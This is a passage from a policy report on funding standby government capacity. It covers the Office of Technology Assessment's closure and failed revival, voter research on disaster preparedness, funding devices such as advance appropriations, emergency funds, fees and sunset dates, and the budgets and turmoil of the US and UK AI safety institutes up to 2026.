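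| Exercises held | Dates, attendance lists and reports on what went wrong | The officials who took part may have left since |
| Meetings chaired | Agencies' own calendars and minutes | Regular meetings may settle nothing, so the minutes should record decisions |

Meetings are the hardest item to check because, as Friedrichs told Goodman, the office did its work "very much behind the scenes". In May 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Patty Murray asked Bolton in a U.S. Senate letter (2018) who was now the top official for global health security, what experience that person had, and how often that person met the leaders of the health agencies. Answering the last question every year, with meeting dates, would reveal an inactive office well before the next outbreak.

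## The closing of the Office of Technology Assessment and the attempts to replace it

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. It stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that set it up, so OTA, like the White House pandemic office, still exists in law but has no staff.

OTA was in daily use, unlike a stockpile. In 1994 it produced 51 reports and testified 38 times to committees, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). The closure left OTA's past reports intact, and some of them had stayed useful for years. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, OTA reissued a 1975 study of tanker safety. But Congress lost the ability to answer future technical questions, including ones nobody had anticipated.

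### How OTA worked

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often took advice on a scientific programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how such complaints led Congress to set up OTA as its own source of advice. OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped its staff at 143, but OTA reported about 200 people in its last years, probably because it had started to count contractors. After inflation, its final full-year budget was only about 5% below its 1992 peak, so OTA had not shrunk much before Congress closed it.

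A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, set OTA's policies. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director, decided which studies could go ahead and reviewed every report before its release.

A study usually began with a request from a committee's chair and its senior member from the other party. Once the board agreed, OTA's staff assembled a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject. The panel on earthquake losses included earth scientists, an insurance executive and an assistant fire chief from Los Angeles County. Staff and contractors did the research, and reviewers checked the draft. The final report described several policies and their likely consequences but did not recommend one.

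Most of the Office of Technology Assessment's in-depth studies took one to two years, according to its last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). The New York Times article *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) put the normal time at 18 months to two years. Committees could ask for briefings, testimony or interim reports in the meantime.

### How Congress closed it

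Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, and their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. OTA accounted for less than 1% of that budget, but closing it would provide 11% of the cut. In December, Senate Republicans voted to recommend abolishing OTA. The House did not formally appoint its members of OTA's board for the new Congress.

| Date in 1995 | What happened |
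|---|---|
| 8 June | A House subcommittee votes to end OTA's funding |
| Later in June | The full House votes to move OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), with $15 million |
| 20 July | The Senate sets aside a rescue amendment by 54 votes to 45 |
| By 31 July | Negotiators from the two chambers agree to close OTA, after a last attempt to fund it fails on a tied vote |
| 29 September | OTA shuts its doors |

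The House plan came from Amo Houghton, a Republican who was due to chair OTA's board. It would have cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and about a third of its budget. The House voted on it three times. Supporters won the first vote. They were losing the second by one when the presiding officer ended it, while two more supporters were running down the aisle to vote. They won the third comfortably the next day. The Congressional Research Service history says the plan failed, but it quotes a Senate committee report confirming that the House adopted it.

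House leaders allowed only amendments that did not raise the bill's total cost. Supporters therefore took the $15 million from the Library of Congress, which includes CRS, and promised to restore it later. The Librarian of Congress apparently doubted that promise and advised members against the plan. In the Senate, supporters proposed taking 1% from each of the other support agencies, and the Library objected to that too.

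COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report from an association of social science organisations, shows that opposition to OTA came from both parties. Harry Reid, a Democratic senator, called the office "a luxury".

Congress provided $3.6 million for the closure. This paid for 60 days of severance and a team of 17 to settle the accounts, send records to the archives and put all 755 OTA reports on CD-ROM. The rest of the staff had worked until the last day, producing a record 61 reports in their final year. Other congressional offices received the computers and furniture.

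Most of OTA's staff found good jobs elsewhere. A House committee had said that CRS or GAO should take over any functions worth keeping, but Congress did not transfer the people who knew how to perform them. OTA's employees also lacked the civil service status that would have helped them move to other agencies. Congress preserved the reports but let the team disperse, much as the Air Force later kept its F-22 tools without the workforce.

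### Whether the critics were right

The most frequent complaint was that OTA was slow, and it was fair. A Congress lasts two years, so a study a committee requested at the start might arrive as the Congress ended. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, admitted that reports sometimes came out after the legislation they should have informed. But the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science and one of the proposed substitutes, was no faster. Its studies took 18 months on average, and arranging the contract often added six to nine months.

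Critics also said that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee, argued that CRS and GAO could do the same job. This may have been true of particular topics, but neither agency filled the gap. CRS mostly wrote short analyses on request, and in 1999 it spread many of its science analysts among its other divisions. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. Congress asked the National Academies for 59 studies in 1997 and 1998, compared with the usual 22 or so per Congress, but the number was back to normal by 2001 and 2002. It may have fallen because the Academies' reports did not meet Congress's needs, or because Congress did not want as much advice as OTA's defenders believed.

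The accusation of bias was based largely on OTA's work on President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of trying to discredit the programme, although it praised OTA's quality controls in the same paper. Three outside reviewers supported the disputed study, but OTA's director had chosen them and Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1995 Curt Weldon, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, said that OTA's reports had provided much of the argument for an $800 million increase in missile defence funding. His statement suggests that OTA did not have a fixed political position, though it does not show that every OTA report was fair.

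Bias was not the main public argument for closing OTA in 1995. Connie Mack, the senator who led the effort, said he had no complaint about the quality of its work. He objected that others did some of the same research and that some of OTA's topics were not strictly technological.

The best explanation for OTA's weakness is that too few members depended on it. Houghton told the House in *In Memoriam* (1995) that OTA served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year. But an ordinary member could not request a study, and the new majority brought in chairs who knew little about the agency. According to a Congressional Quarterly article quoted in AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), OTA had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill." John Gibbons, who had run OTA for 14 years, similarly told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one."

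Supporters replied that OTA paid for itself. They said its study of a Social Security plan to buy computers had helped the government save $368 million, almost 17 times OTA's yearly budget. OTA's allies had an interest in crediting it, and someone else might have found the same problem. But even a tenth of those savings would cover OTA's budget for more than a year and a half.

These complaints do not explain why Congress acted in 1995, since several dated from the 1970s. Graves and Schuman (2019), in *Fact Sheet*, argue that the new majority mainly wanted the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. If so, better reports would not have saved OTA. Graves and Schuman are sympathetic to OTA, but they also quote an unsympathetic source, Heritage, which said that OTA did "good work and useful work" but that closing it would make it far easier to eliminate other government functions.

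### A law without money

Because OTA's law is still in force, Congress could restart the agency simply by funding it. There is a precedent in the Administrative Conference of the United States, another small federal body, which lost its funding in 1995 and returned in 2009 with $1.5 million. The attempts to do the same for OTA have failed:

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | House bills to authorise $20 million a year | No action after referral to a subcommittee |
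| 2007 | A Senate bill to authorise $25 million a year | No action after referral to a committee |
| 2011 to 2018 | Five House amendments, at least four of them for $2.5 million | All rejected, including by 179 votes to 223 in 2016 |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House's spending bill for fiscal 2020 | Left out of the final law |

Because the law survives, Congress would not have to write a new one to reopen OTA, but it would have to rebuild almost everything else. The two chambers would have to appoint a board, the board would have to find a director, and the director would have to hire staff and find offices. The $6 million would have been about 18% of OTA's 1995 budget after inflation. OTA's history suggests that writing the US government's AI testing centre into law may not be enough to keep it working.

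Like Houghton in 1995, the sponsors also had to take the money from another part of the budget. Their amendments drew on funds for maintaining the Capitol and other congressional buildings, so members who thought OTA was useful could still prefer to spend the money on maintenance.

Reviving OTA under the old law would also have restored its old design. In September 2019 Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced nearly identical bills to change that design. The bills would have let any member request a study and let staff give quick briefings without the board's review. They went to committee and had made no further progress by April 2020. A House committee on modernising Congress had unanimously recommended an improved OTA in July 2019, but the House left it out of the package of reforms it passed in March 2020.

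By then GAO's growing role had become an argument against reviving OTA. Congress had commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study lawmakers' need for scientific advice, and the academy published its report in October 2019. The report did not evaluate a revival of OTA because the study panel believed Congress had already chosen GAO for the job. It recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office to help Congress use their advice. One panel member, Michael McCord, questioned whether there was enough support to sustain a revived OTA when Congress had declined to fund it for 25 years.

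### What GAO built instead

In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment, and in November 2002 GAO published a report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. It published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, half of them since 2016, and none from 2006 to 2009 or from 2012 to 2014.

By a rough estimate, OTA produced full assessments at about 16 times GAO's yearly rate. OTA's total of about 750 publications is 47 times GAO's count, but it includes background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. In OTA's final year, 26 of its 61 reports were full assessments. If that share held throughout its life, OTA produced about 320 full assessments in 22 years, or roughly 15 a year, while GAO averaged just under one. The estimate is rough because the final year was unusual, with staff cutting some studies short. GAO's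 count also leaves out its audits of science programmes and its other technical work for committees.

In January 2019, 23 years after OTA closed, GAO announced a dedicated science and technology team. It began with 49 staff and planned to have 70 by the end of that fiscal year and eventually 100 to 140. The upper figure is close to OTA's old staff limit of 143, but GAO's team also audits federal research programmes, writes guides to estimating costs and runs a laboratory for new auditing methods.

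The GAO team grew to more than 100 people in the early 2020s. It also began to publish two-page explanations of new technologies, which partly address the old complaint about slow reports. Critics also doubt that GAO can replace OTA because it is an organisation of auditors, its reports have offered fewer policy options than OTA's did, and it has had fewer subject specialists for members of Congress to consult informally.

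The team's funding depends on GAO's. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's whole budget by almost half for fiscal 2026. GAO was then in dispute with the administration over money it said the government had unlawfully withheld, which had little to do with technology assessment. Congress rejected the cut and kept GAO's budget at about $812 million. If Congress had accepted the cut and GAO had spread it evenly, a science team of 100 would have lost about 50 people. GAO was again relying on temporary funding at the end of November 2026, because there was still no regular spending law for fiscal 2027.

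As of 2020, GAO's team had money but, unlike the defunded OTA, no law of its own that authorised technology assessments, because Congress had given its instructions mainly in committee reports. GAO could therefore shrink the team without a vote in Congress, and outsiders might not notice until it published fewer reports.

### What might have saved OTA

OTA might have survived 1995 with a few more votes. The July motion against the rescue would have failed if five senators had changed sides, and one more vote among the negotiators would have broken the tie in OTA's favour. Even then, its opponents could have tried again the following year.

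More members would probably have defended OTA if they had used it themselves. Suppose it had reserved 15 of its 143 posts for short answers, and each person had handled two requests a week for 40 weeks a year. It could have answered 1,200 requests a year, more than two for every member of Congress. But this would have left fewer staff for longer studies and strengthened the charge that OTA duplicated CRS, which already answered members' questions. OTA would have had to limit the service to questions that needed its specialists.

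Faster reports would have weakened the critics' best argument, but in OTA's early years some critics complained that it produced too many short analyses. It would have been better to publish interim findings when a committee was about to write a bill and finish the full study afterwards. OTA did this when asked, but it could have made interim reports a standard part of every long study.

A host agency would have given OTA the most protection against a symbolic cut. GAO was facing a 25% cut in 1995, about five times OTA's budget, and its head asked only for two years to carry it out. A large agency can survive a cut of that size, but OTA was small enough for Congress to eliminate with one budget line. The House plan would have kept about 140 of OTA's staff together at first, although CRS might have dispersed them when it reorganised in 1999.

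Such a move can work only if the host institution supports it. The Library of Congress had good reason to resist a plan that took the $15 million from its own budget and offered only a promise to pay it back. Houghton's plan would have had a better chance if Congress had added the money to the Library's budget when OTA's staff moved there. Congress could also have kept OTA's board and required CRS to report each year how many of the transferred specialists still worked on technology assessments, to guard against their later dispersal.

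## Choosing funding rules that survive quiet years

Even with a better host or faster reports, OTA would still have needed a new vote for its money every year. Most standby capacity also needs a yearly vote, and in a quiet year it competes with programmes whose benefits people can already see. A common explanation for why it loses is that voters reward politicians for helping after a disaster but not for preparing for one.

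### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this explanation on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly all of the 3,141 counties, they collected the vote share of the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief was mostly direct payments, such as those to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness included flood defences, fire training and planning for earthquakes.

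Counties that flood often may also vote differently from those that don't, so the model compared each county with itself at other elections and removed national swings. It also controlled for the damage and for the party's previous vote share.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Only relief paid to individuals won votes; shared relief, such as money for clearing debris, did not. Federal spending also favored relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

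The neglected spending appears to have saved much more than it cost. Adding 1% to preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, a saving of about $7.37 per dollar. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar saved about $15 in total when later cycles are included, after allowing for interest and wear. Their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27, and even $3 would be a good return. They warn that the next project would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

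### Whether voters dislike prevention

Later work on French local elections supports the main finding. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that prevention plans reduced the effect of disasters on municipal budgets, but that voters did not reward the mayors responsible for the plans.

The main challenge is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which points out that election results do not show what people want. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. A smaller survey in 2023 gave similar results, so the pandemic probably does not explain them. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on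 relief.

Every survey respondent was told what these governors had done, but in a real election few voters know whether the government repaired a levee. The two studies are therefore compatible, since people may favour prevention and still not reward it because they never hear about it. Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes and found that nine of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention (82%) had passed, compared with 75% of referendums in general. The general rate would predict about eight, so the result shows only that prevention is not unusually unpopular. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials who expect no reward from voters are wrong, but a test with imaginary governors can't establish that.

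Voters may also doubt that preparedness works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in a flood-prone part of Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief, but valued preparedness about as much when they learned that it had limited the damage. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a mathematical model to show that even rational voters may punish prevention spending because they cannot tell whether a politician is protecting them or profiting from the contracts.

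If the problem is that people don't know what an agency can do, or doubt it, the agency can help by publishing the results of its exercises, but it will still need funding in years when nobody reads them.

### Panic and neglect

In global health, this problem is usually called the cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak brings money and promises, then another crisis takes priority and the money runs out before countries have built lasting capacity. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which the World Bank set up, published *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* in 2017. According to the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, most countries still not prepared for a pandemic*, the group made 12 recommendations for steadier financing.

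Public concern can fade within two years. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. Healy and Malhotra report that by mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

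CDC's emergency preparedness grants to health departments show the cycle over a longer period. They support 62 state, local and territorial departments, according to CDC's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP)* (2026). The grants grew rapidly after the 2001 anthrax attacks and later declined. Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts* gives the peak and the decline, and Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) gives the latest figures.

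| Fiscal year | Grants | Compared with 2002, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940m | – |
| 2016 | $651m | 31% lower |
| 2025 | $735m | 22% lower |
| 2026 | $735m | 22% lower |

Prices rose by about 80% between 2002 and 2026, so the 2026 grants buy well under half of what the 2002 grants did. Congress spent enormous sums on the Covid emergency, but it raised the regular grants by only 9%, from $675 million in fiscal 2020 to $735 million in 2023, which was less than inflation over those three years. The grants have stayed at that level since.

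### Writing the capacity into law

A statute can require a government to keep a body, a set number of staff or a set amount of equipment. Officials then cannot abolish that capacity on their own, as they could with the White House pandemic directorate.

The US Marine Corps shrank so much after the Second World War that it struggled to assemble a full division for Korea. In 1952 Congress required it to have at least three combat divisions and three air wings, and it has kept that structure ever since. The law helped, but the Marines also have loyal supporters and regular work.

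OTA's statute failed when its funding stopped, but a legal minimum can fail even while funding continues. Since 2022 the law has required the Navy to keep at least 31 amphibious warfare ships, which carry Marines and their equipment. Federal auditors reported in 2024 that the Navy had 32, but half were in poor condition. A legal minimum should therefore specify both a number and a condition that inspectors can test, such as whether the ships are ready to sail.

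### Money that lasts longer than a year

If Congress lets an appropriation last beyond the fiscal year, an agency can save the money for an emergency and does not have to rush contracts in September.

When the Zika virus was spreading in the Americas in 2016, Congress could not agree on emergency funding. The money it had provided for Ebola in December 2014 was still available, so the Obama administration moved about $510 million of it to the Zika response.

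An unspent balance is vulnerable because it attracts people who want to spend it on something else. In the 2023 deal to raise the federal debt limit, Congress took back more than $20 billion of unspent Covid money. It has treated physical reserves the same way. In 2015 and 2016, it ordered sales from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil store, to help pay for highways and medical research.

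Congress can also approve money now for later fiscal years, called an advance appropriation. It has funded veterans' medical care a year ahead since fiscal 2011, and veterans' hospitals stayed open when most other funding lapsed for 16 days in October 2013.

### Project BioShield's ten-year fund

Project BioShield, which bought the anthrax and smallpox products in the stockpile, was a much longer test. Companies would not develop drugs with no other buyer unless they believed the government would still have money to buy them years later, so Congress provided $5.6 billion in advance for fiscal 2004 to 2013.

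The fund gave companies a visible market, but Congress did not leave all the money in it. HHS committed about $3.3 billion to buying products, and Congress cancelled or transferred the remaining $2.3 billion, some of it to other biodefence work such as developing new drugs. Even when one Congress promises money for ten years, a later one can cancel or redirect it.

The guarantee also did not ensure that any company could make the products. In 2004 HHS agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Payment depended mainly on delivery, so VaxGen had to finance years of development itself. It fell behind, and HHS cancelled the contract in 2006. Congress then created BARDA, which could pay for development in stages.

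After 2013 BioShield went back to yearly funding. Congress authorised $2.8 billion for the next five years and provided about $2.2 billion. This averaged nearly $450 million a year, more than the $330 million a year HHS had committed from the ten-year fund. But yearly funding was less predictable. It began at $255 million and was $710 million four years later. A large drug company could cope with such changes, but a small one with no other customer might not survive the years of low funding.

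### Standing emergency funds

An emergency fund holds money that officials can spend as soon as a disaster meets set conditions. This shortens the delay, D, in the break-even rule. The fund cannot replace a yearly budget, because money in an account does not keep a team in practice.

FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund works fairly well. Its money does not expire, and Congress adds to it every year. The 2011 budget law let Congress exceed its general spending limits for these additions, up to an amount based on the previous ten years. When the balance runs low, as it did in August 2023 and August 2024, FEMA postpones long-term rebuilding payments and keeps the remaining money for urgent help.

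The Public Health Emergency Fund has existed since 1983, but Congress has rarely put money in it. It held $57,000 when Zika arrived. President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion in February 2016, and Congress provided $1.1 billion at the end of September. While waiting for that money, CDC took about $44 million from its preparedness grants to states, which left health departments less ready for the next emergency.

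The two funds differ mainly in how often people see them used. Storms and floods hit many congressional districts every year, and FEMA pays some of the victims directly. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward this kind of spending. Serious epidemics are rare, and the money for them goes to laboratories and health departments.

A small fund can still be useful. In fiscal 2019 Congress created a reserve for infectious diseases at CDC. In January 2020 HHS made up to $105 million from it available for Covid, about six weeks before the first emergency funding law.

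Strict payment conditions, however, can delay or block money in the emergencies it is meant for. The World Bank sold bonds whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak met certain criteria. A large Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 never triggered a payout. Covid met the criteria only at the end of March 2020, after it had spread around the world, and the scheme then paid poor countries about $196 million. *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* (Sharma et al.) still recommends a rapid-response fund, but one designed for the way pandemics develop.

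### Fees on industry

A government can charge the companies whose products it examines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees for reviewing new drugs, and the FDA used them to hire reviewers. Typical approval times fell by about half over the next decade.

Two features of the scheme make FDA's funding steadier. FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level, which discourages Congress from using fees to replace tax funding. Since fiscal 2018, about 80% of the fee revenue has come from yearly charges on approved drugs and 20% from new applications. If the fees came only from applications, revenue would fall in a slow year, but FDA would still have to pay its reviewers.

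The fees helped during the long funding lapse of 2018–19, when FDA kept reviewing applications that companies had already paid for. But the automatic federal budget cuts of 2013 still kept FDA from spending more than $80 million in fees until Congress released the money the following year.

Fees suit capacity that does regular work for identifiable companies. They are a poor way to pay for a stockpile of antidotes, because it has no regular applicants to charge.

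### A host or several funders

A host agency with steady work can fund a standby team from a budget that already has supporters. Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, studies chemical weapons every year to protect soldiers. When a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018, the laboratory's scientists identified it within days.

A host agency may put its other priorities first. FEMA joined the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. The department was concentrating on terrorism and moved much of FEMA's preparedness work to other offices. After the poor response to Katrina, Congress returned that work in 2006 and barred the department's secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions. A host arrangement needs a similar rule from the start, along with a separate budget line.

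When a standby body has several funders, no single funder can close it. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year and is not replaced. A body with one funder then has a 40% chance of losing all its funding within ten years. With five equal funders who decide independently, that chance falls to about 1%. But the body still loses 40% of its funding on average, and there is a 32% chance that at least three of the five will leave. Having several funders therefore offers much less protection to a team that needs most of its budget to stay above its minimum sustaining rate.

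The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban has stayed effective under shared funding. Member states have paid for it since 1997, even though the treaty has never come into force, and the network has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

Shared funding works less well when one member pays far more than the others. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) describes how the United States, long the leading funder of global health security, largely withdrew from this work in 2025. The World Health Organization, which had relied on the United States for about 15% of its money, cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%. It survived, as a body with many funders should, but became much smaller. Capping any one funder's share at perhaps a quarter would limit such a loss, though it might also mean refusing money.

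### The case against protection

Each of these funding rules takes a decision away from a future legislature, which may have good reasons to choose differently. Voters in 2036 will face different risks, and they can't remove the politicians who made the promise in 2026.

Protected funding can also outlast its purpose. In 1954 Congress began subsidising American wool, partly because the armed forces needed it for uniforms. The money came from wool tariffs, so the programme didn't have to compete for a yearly budget. The Pentagon removed wool from its list of strategic materials in 1960, but Congress did not vote to end the subsidy until 1993.

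Protecting one programme also makes cuts elsewhere deeper. If a legislature protects 60% of a budget and then has to cut the total by 5%, the other 40% loses an eighth of its money. Once most programmes are protected, the few that aren't bear all the risk of cuts, and some of them may be more valuable than the protected ones.

Industry fees may also make a regulator hesitate to upset the firms that pay them. The US Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it regulated, and those banks could often switch regulators by changing their charters. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. The office's examiners found serious problems at the bank for years but rarely forced it to fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office soon afterwards. Fees were not the only cause, but a compulsory fee, with no choice of regulator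 and a limit on any one firm's share, would have made the office less dependent on individual banks.

### Sunset dates and reviews

A sunset date ends a programme unless the legislature renews it. Texas has applied such dates to most of its agencies since 1977. A commission reviews each agency about every 12 years, and the process has abolished or merged more than 90 of them. Sunset dates help remove obsolete agencies, but they also let opponents close a useful one by doing nothing. In 2017 Texas legislators tied up the renewal of the state's medical board in a dispute over which toilets transgender people could use, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

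Congress keeps funding many programmes whose authorisations have expired, so an expiry date alone does little to make legislators examine them.

Reviews are more useful when they come well before the money ends. For a six-year fund, outside reviewers could report in the fourth year on whether the hazard still exists, whether the capacity has passed a realistic test and whether something cheaper would do the same job. If the legislature failed to act, the fund could continue for one more year at the same level, giving legislators time to renew the programme or close it properly. The drug-review fees are close to this model. They expire every five years, FDA and the industry negotiate new terms in advance, and Congress has renewed them every time. But the companies help set the terms on which FDA will examine them, so a review of a fee-funded regulator also needs people who are paid by neither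 the regulator nor the industry.

### Matching the rule to the capacity

A government will usually need two or more devices together, because one that protects the money may not protect the rank, skills or readiness the money is meant to buy.

| Capacity | Main device | What to add | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Money that does not expire, reserved for replacement | A yearly public count of usable stock | The legislature takes the unspent balance |
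| Production line | Advance appropriations for several years of minimum orders | Payments for development and for successful test batches | The government keeps buying a product it no longer needs |
| Specialist team | A host agency with related daily work | A separate budget line and a minimum number of experienced staff; fees if the team examines companies' products | The host gives the staff other work, or the team becomes dependent on the companies |
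| Coordinating office | A statute that sets the head's rank and a minimum staff | Its own small appropriation and published exercises | The head of government ignores the office |
| Advisory body | Several funders with a cap on each share, or a host with its own budget line | Regular services for many legislators | Too few people use its work to defend it |
| Extra capacity in a crisis | A standing emergency fund with simple conditions for release | Automatic refilling after use | The fund has money but no trained people to spend it on |

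## How AI safety institutes have been funded and staffed since 2023

An AI safety institute is a government team that finds out what advanced AI models can do and what harm they might cause. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable current ones, often before companies release them. They also advise ministers, help to write technical standards and build evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure an ability such as breaking into a computer network. Unlike the staff of the pandemic vaccine plants, they stay in practice through this regular work. But models change every few months, so an evaluator who stops working soon falls behind. AI companies also want to hire the same people.

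Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023. Neither is established by statute, and neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| First name | US AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | CAISI from June 2025, CAISSI from autumn 2026 | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) from February 2025 |
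| Host | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly money in 2026 | $10m from Congress and about $5m from a loan | About £66m, before an increase announced in October |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Highest usual technical pay | A little under $200,000 | About £145,000, or $195,000 |
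| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Test reports | None published since about June 2026 | Published regularly |

The staff comparison comes from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety research.

The top British and American salaries are nearly the same, so pay does not explain why the British team is so much larger. Both governments pay far less than the leading AI companies. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told Congress in July that the American centre needed money to bring in talented people for tours of duty, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

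Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about CAISI's skill, because it may have passed on findings privately. Transformer also says that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

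### The American record

FedScoop reports that the American centre received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2026 wording, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and allows "up to" $10 million of that for the centre, which therefore has no guaranteed minimum. NIST's total appropriation was $1.85 billion, according to a letter to House appropriators published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), so the centre's share was about 0.5%. At 3% inflation, the third year's $10 million bought about 6% less than the first year's.

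In 2026 the centre also had about $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan made by the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies upgrade their computer systems. When the loan ends, the centre will lose a third of its funding unless Congress replaces the money.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Officials told MeriTalk that dropping "safety" reflected a new focus on innovation and standards. CAISI still kept its budget and continued to test models, and in autumn 2025 it published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants to write CAISI into law, said in January 2026 that it had many of the same functions under both presidents. At the same hearing, Kratsios said that it should concentrate on standards, NIST's traditional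 strength.

The centre lost more in 2026, although its appropriation did not fall. The main public account is *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News in November. CNA relayed an October report from The Information, a technology news site. Some of the events are public, while accounts of others rely on unnamed sources.

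| When in 2026 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | The new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days | Transformer and ABC News both report it. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer |
| May | The Commerce Department removed web text about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI | A public change, which the department did not explain |
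| June | The centre stopped publishing its assessments of models | A public change. Transformer says the administration ordered it, and Congress began asking why in August |
| July or later | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months | ABC News reports it. NIST's head is also acting director of the centre |
| By October | The centre became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | A public change |
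| October | The White House planned to take in three of the centre's senior officials | An unnamed White House official, quoted by The Information |
| By November | A White House office asked the centre's officials to report to it informally | Two unnamed former officials, quoted by the Associated Press |

The latest name follows Trump's instruction to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

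The administration has given a reason for only some of these changes. The unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. If so, the White House did not take over the centre entirely on its own initiative. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

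Moving the officials could have some benefits. In the first half of 2026 the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6, and CAISI played only a minor part in either decision. Fall was briefed on what Anthropic's model could do, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders mainly determined the outcome. A centre whose leaders work alongside those aides might have more influence. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought it might also get more money.

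Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders cannot check for this while the assessments stay unpublished. The move also resembles the absorption of the White House pandemic office in 2018, though these officials would gain access to senior people. But a small technical team would lose three of its leaders from daily work while it has no permanent director.

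### The bills and the 2027 budget

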